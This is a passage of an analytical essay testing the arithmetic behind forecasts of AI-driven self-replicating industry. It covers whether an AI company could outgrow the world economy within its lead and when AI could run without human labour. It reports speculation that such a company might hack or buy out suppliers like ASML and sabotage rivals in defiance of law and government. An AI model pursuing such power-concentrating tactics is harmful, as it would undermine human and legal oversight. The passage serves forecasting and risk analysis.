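The table shows the starting capital, in trillions of dollars, that the company would need to reach $400 trillion before its lead ran out.

| Doubling time | 6-month lead | 9-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 283 | 238 | 100 |
| 6 months | 200 | 141 | 25 |
| 3 months | 100 | 50 | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.00002 |

With a one-year doubling time and a lead of nine months, the company would have to start with more than half as much capital as the rest of the world. Plants that run nonstop using present methods might double in six months, but the company would still need to start with 141 trillion dollars. Kokotajlo's claim therefore requires either new production technology or a much longer lead.

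He argued that the first doubling could take 2.4 months if the speed of production then doubled after every three doublings. This is correct for a $1 trillion seed and a period of nine months if the machines improve continuously, but the last doubling would take only ten days. If no doubling could take less than three months, the company would have $8 trillion after nine months, 2% of its target.

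In the comments under the Forethought essay, Davidson became more open to the idea. He thought the clock should start after the rapid self-improvement of AI software had ended, because the company would by then have better AI and more time for experiments with robots. But he called his own starting capital too high and his nine-month lead generous. In the version he thought most plausible, the lead was about six months, the capital was 250 billion dollars, and doublings took about a month at first and then got shorter.

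At a steady one doubling a month, that company would reach only 16 trillion dollars in six months, 4% of the 400 trillion target. It would reach the target in about four months if its growth rate doubled with every three doublings, and in about five and a half months if its growth rate doubled with every five. Davidson's scenario is arithmetically possible, but only if factories end up copying themselves in a week or less. He still bet against the company, and he doubted that anyone could know whether doubling times would fall below three months so soon after the software improvements ended.

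Kokotajlo answered that superintelligent AI might design and build nanotechnology, machines assembled at the scale of molecules, within three months. He put the chance between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed it was above 5%. No industrial data can test this because the method does not exist.

Another of Kokotajlo's numbers is easier to test. To argue that rivals could not copy new technology in time, he imagined a country progressing at 100 times normal speed. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, so at 100 times that speed they would double every 3.6 months and grow 3.2 times in six months. An economy with a quarter of world output would end up with just over half if the others stood still. A company with 250 billion dollars would have about 800 billion, which would still leave it far behind the rest of the world. Kokotajlo also expected a six-month lead at that speed to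 equal 50 years of progress in weapons. That is a separate route to power because it depends on how good the weapons are, while the count of doublings measures only how much a group can make.

Davidson's other objection was that the company would need help from existing firms, which might demand a large share of the gains. His main example was the chip-equipment maker ASML, which could wait six months and deal with a rival instead. Kokotajlo replied that the company could hack ASML, buy it, or outbid it for its suppliers and build its own machines in under six months. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such firms keep their secrets on computers without an internet connection and in people's heads. He also expected copying ASML through its suppliers to take many months, since ASML's factories contain years of those suppliers' output.

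With 1 trillion dollars and a steady doubling time of one month, the company would need 8.6 of its nine months under the formula, so it could hand over only about 4% of its surplus. If suppliers took half the surplus, its doubling time would rise to two months and it would need 17 months.

Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that a company might keep its monopoly for years by sabotaging its rivals. With a two-year lead, a company that doubled every three months could start with 1.6 trillion dollars. This scenario is much less demanding technically, but the sabotage would have to work. Davidson pointed out that hacking rivals is illegal and may leave traces, and that governments rarely let one private company monopolise critical technology. Kokotajlo expected that a company would break the law if it thought it could get away with it, and that political decisions would come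 quickly in a crisis.

### A sceptic's forecast

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without any human work. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

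Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype, with all the abilities expected of a human body, to between 100 million and a billion cheap and easily repaired robots. From a single robot, that is 27 to 30 doublings, one every four to nine months. This is surprisingly fast for a sceptic, partly because the count starts from one machine, although existing factories could easily make the first few thousand. Starting from 10,000 robots instead gives a doubling time of 7 to 18 months, close to the estimates for automated industry. At that speed, the running case would take 7 to 19 years.

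Lee's forecast also counts robots instead of the whole industrial base, which is the third error in the table. If each robot needed as much equipment as an American manufacturing workplace, about 1.35 million dollars, 100 million robots would need 135 trillion dollars of equipment. That is a third of Davidson's estimate of world capital, but many robots could take over workplaces that people use now, which would reduce the need for new equipment.

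Cotra and Lee therefore disagree less about the speed of the scale-up than about when it can start and how many robots it has to produce. Lee thinks today's humanoids are nowhere near good enough, especially their hands. Cotra thinks they mostly lack good enough AI, and that millions of robots could sustain a self-sufficient AI population. Reaching 1 million robots takes 6.6 fewer doublings than reaching 100 million. If makers produced 10,000 suitable robots in the first year and doubled output every year, their total would pass 1 million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth.

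Lee's distrust of early growth comes from experience. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He also mentions Waymo, whose self-driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could predict how long the remaining improvement would take. Lee picked both examples himself, and both products had to work among the public, while robots in a closed factory would not.

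Lee worries about a robot that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory with a worn-out elbow motor. The formula can account for such repairs. A workplace built around one robot adds about 670,000 dollars of value a year, of which about 120,000 replaces other worn equipment, leaving about 550,000. If a robot costs 100,000 dollars and lasts ten years, the workplace's capital doubles in a little under two years. If it lasts six months, doubling takes almost three years. If it lasts less than about nine weeks, replacing robots costs more than the remaining 550,000 dollars a year, and the group shrinks. At 30,000 dollars per robot, the limit is about three weeks. A claim about self-copying factories therefore needs to include how long the robots last as well as how fast the factories can build them.
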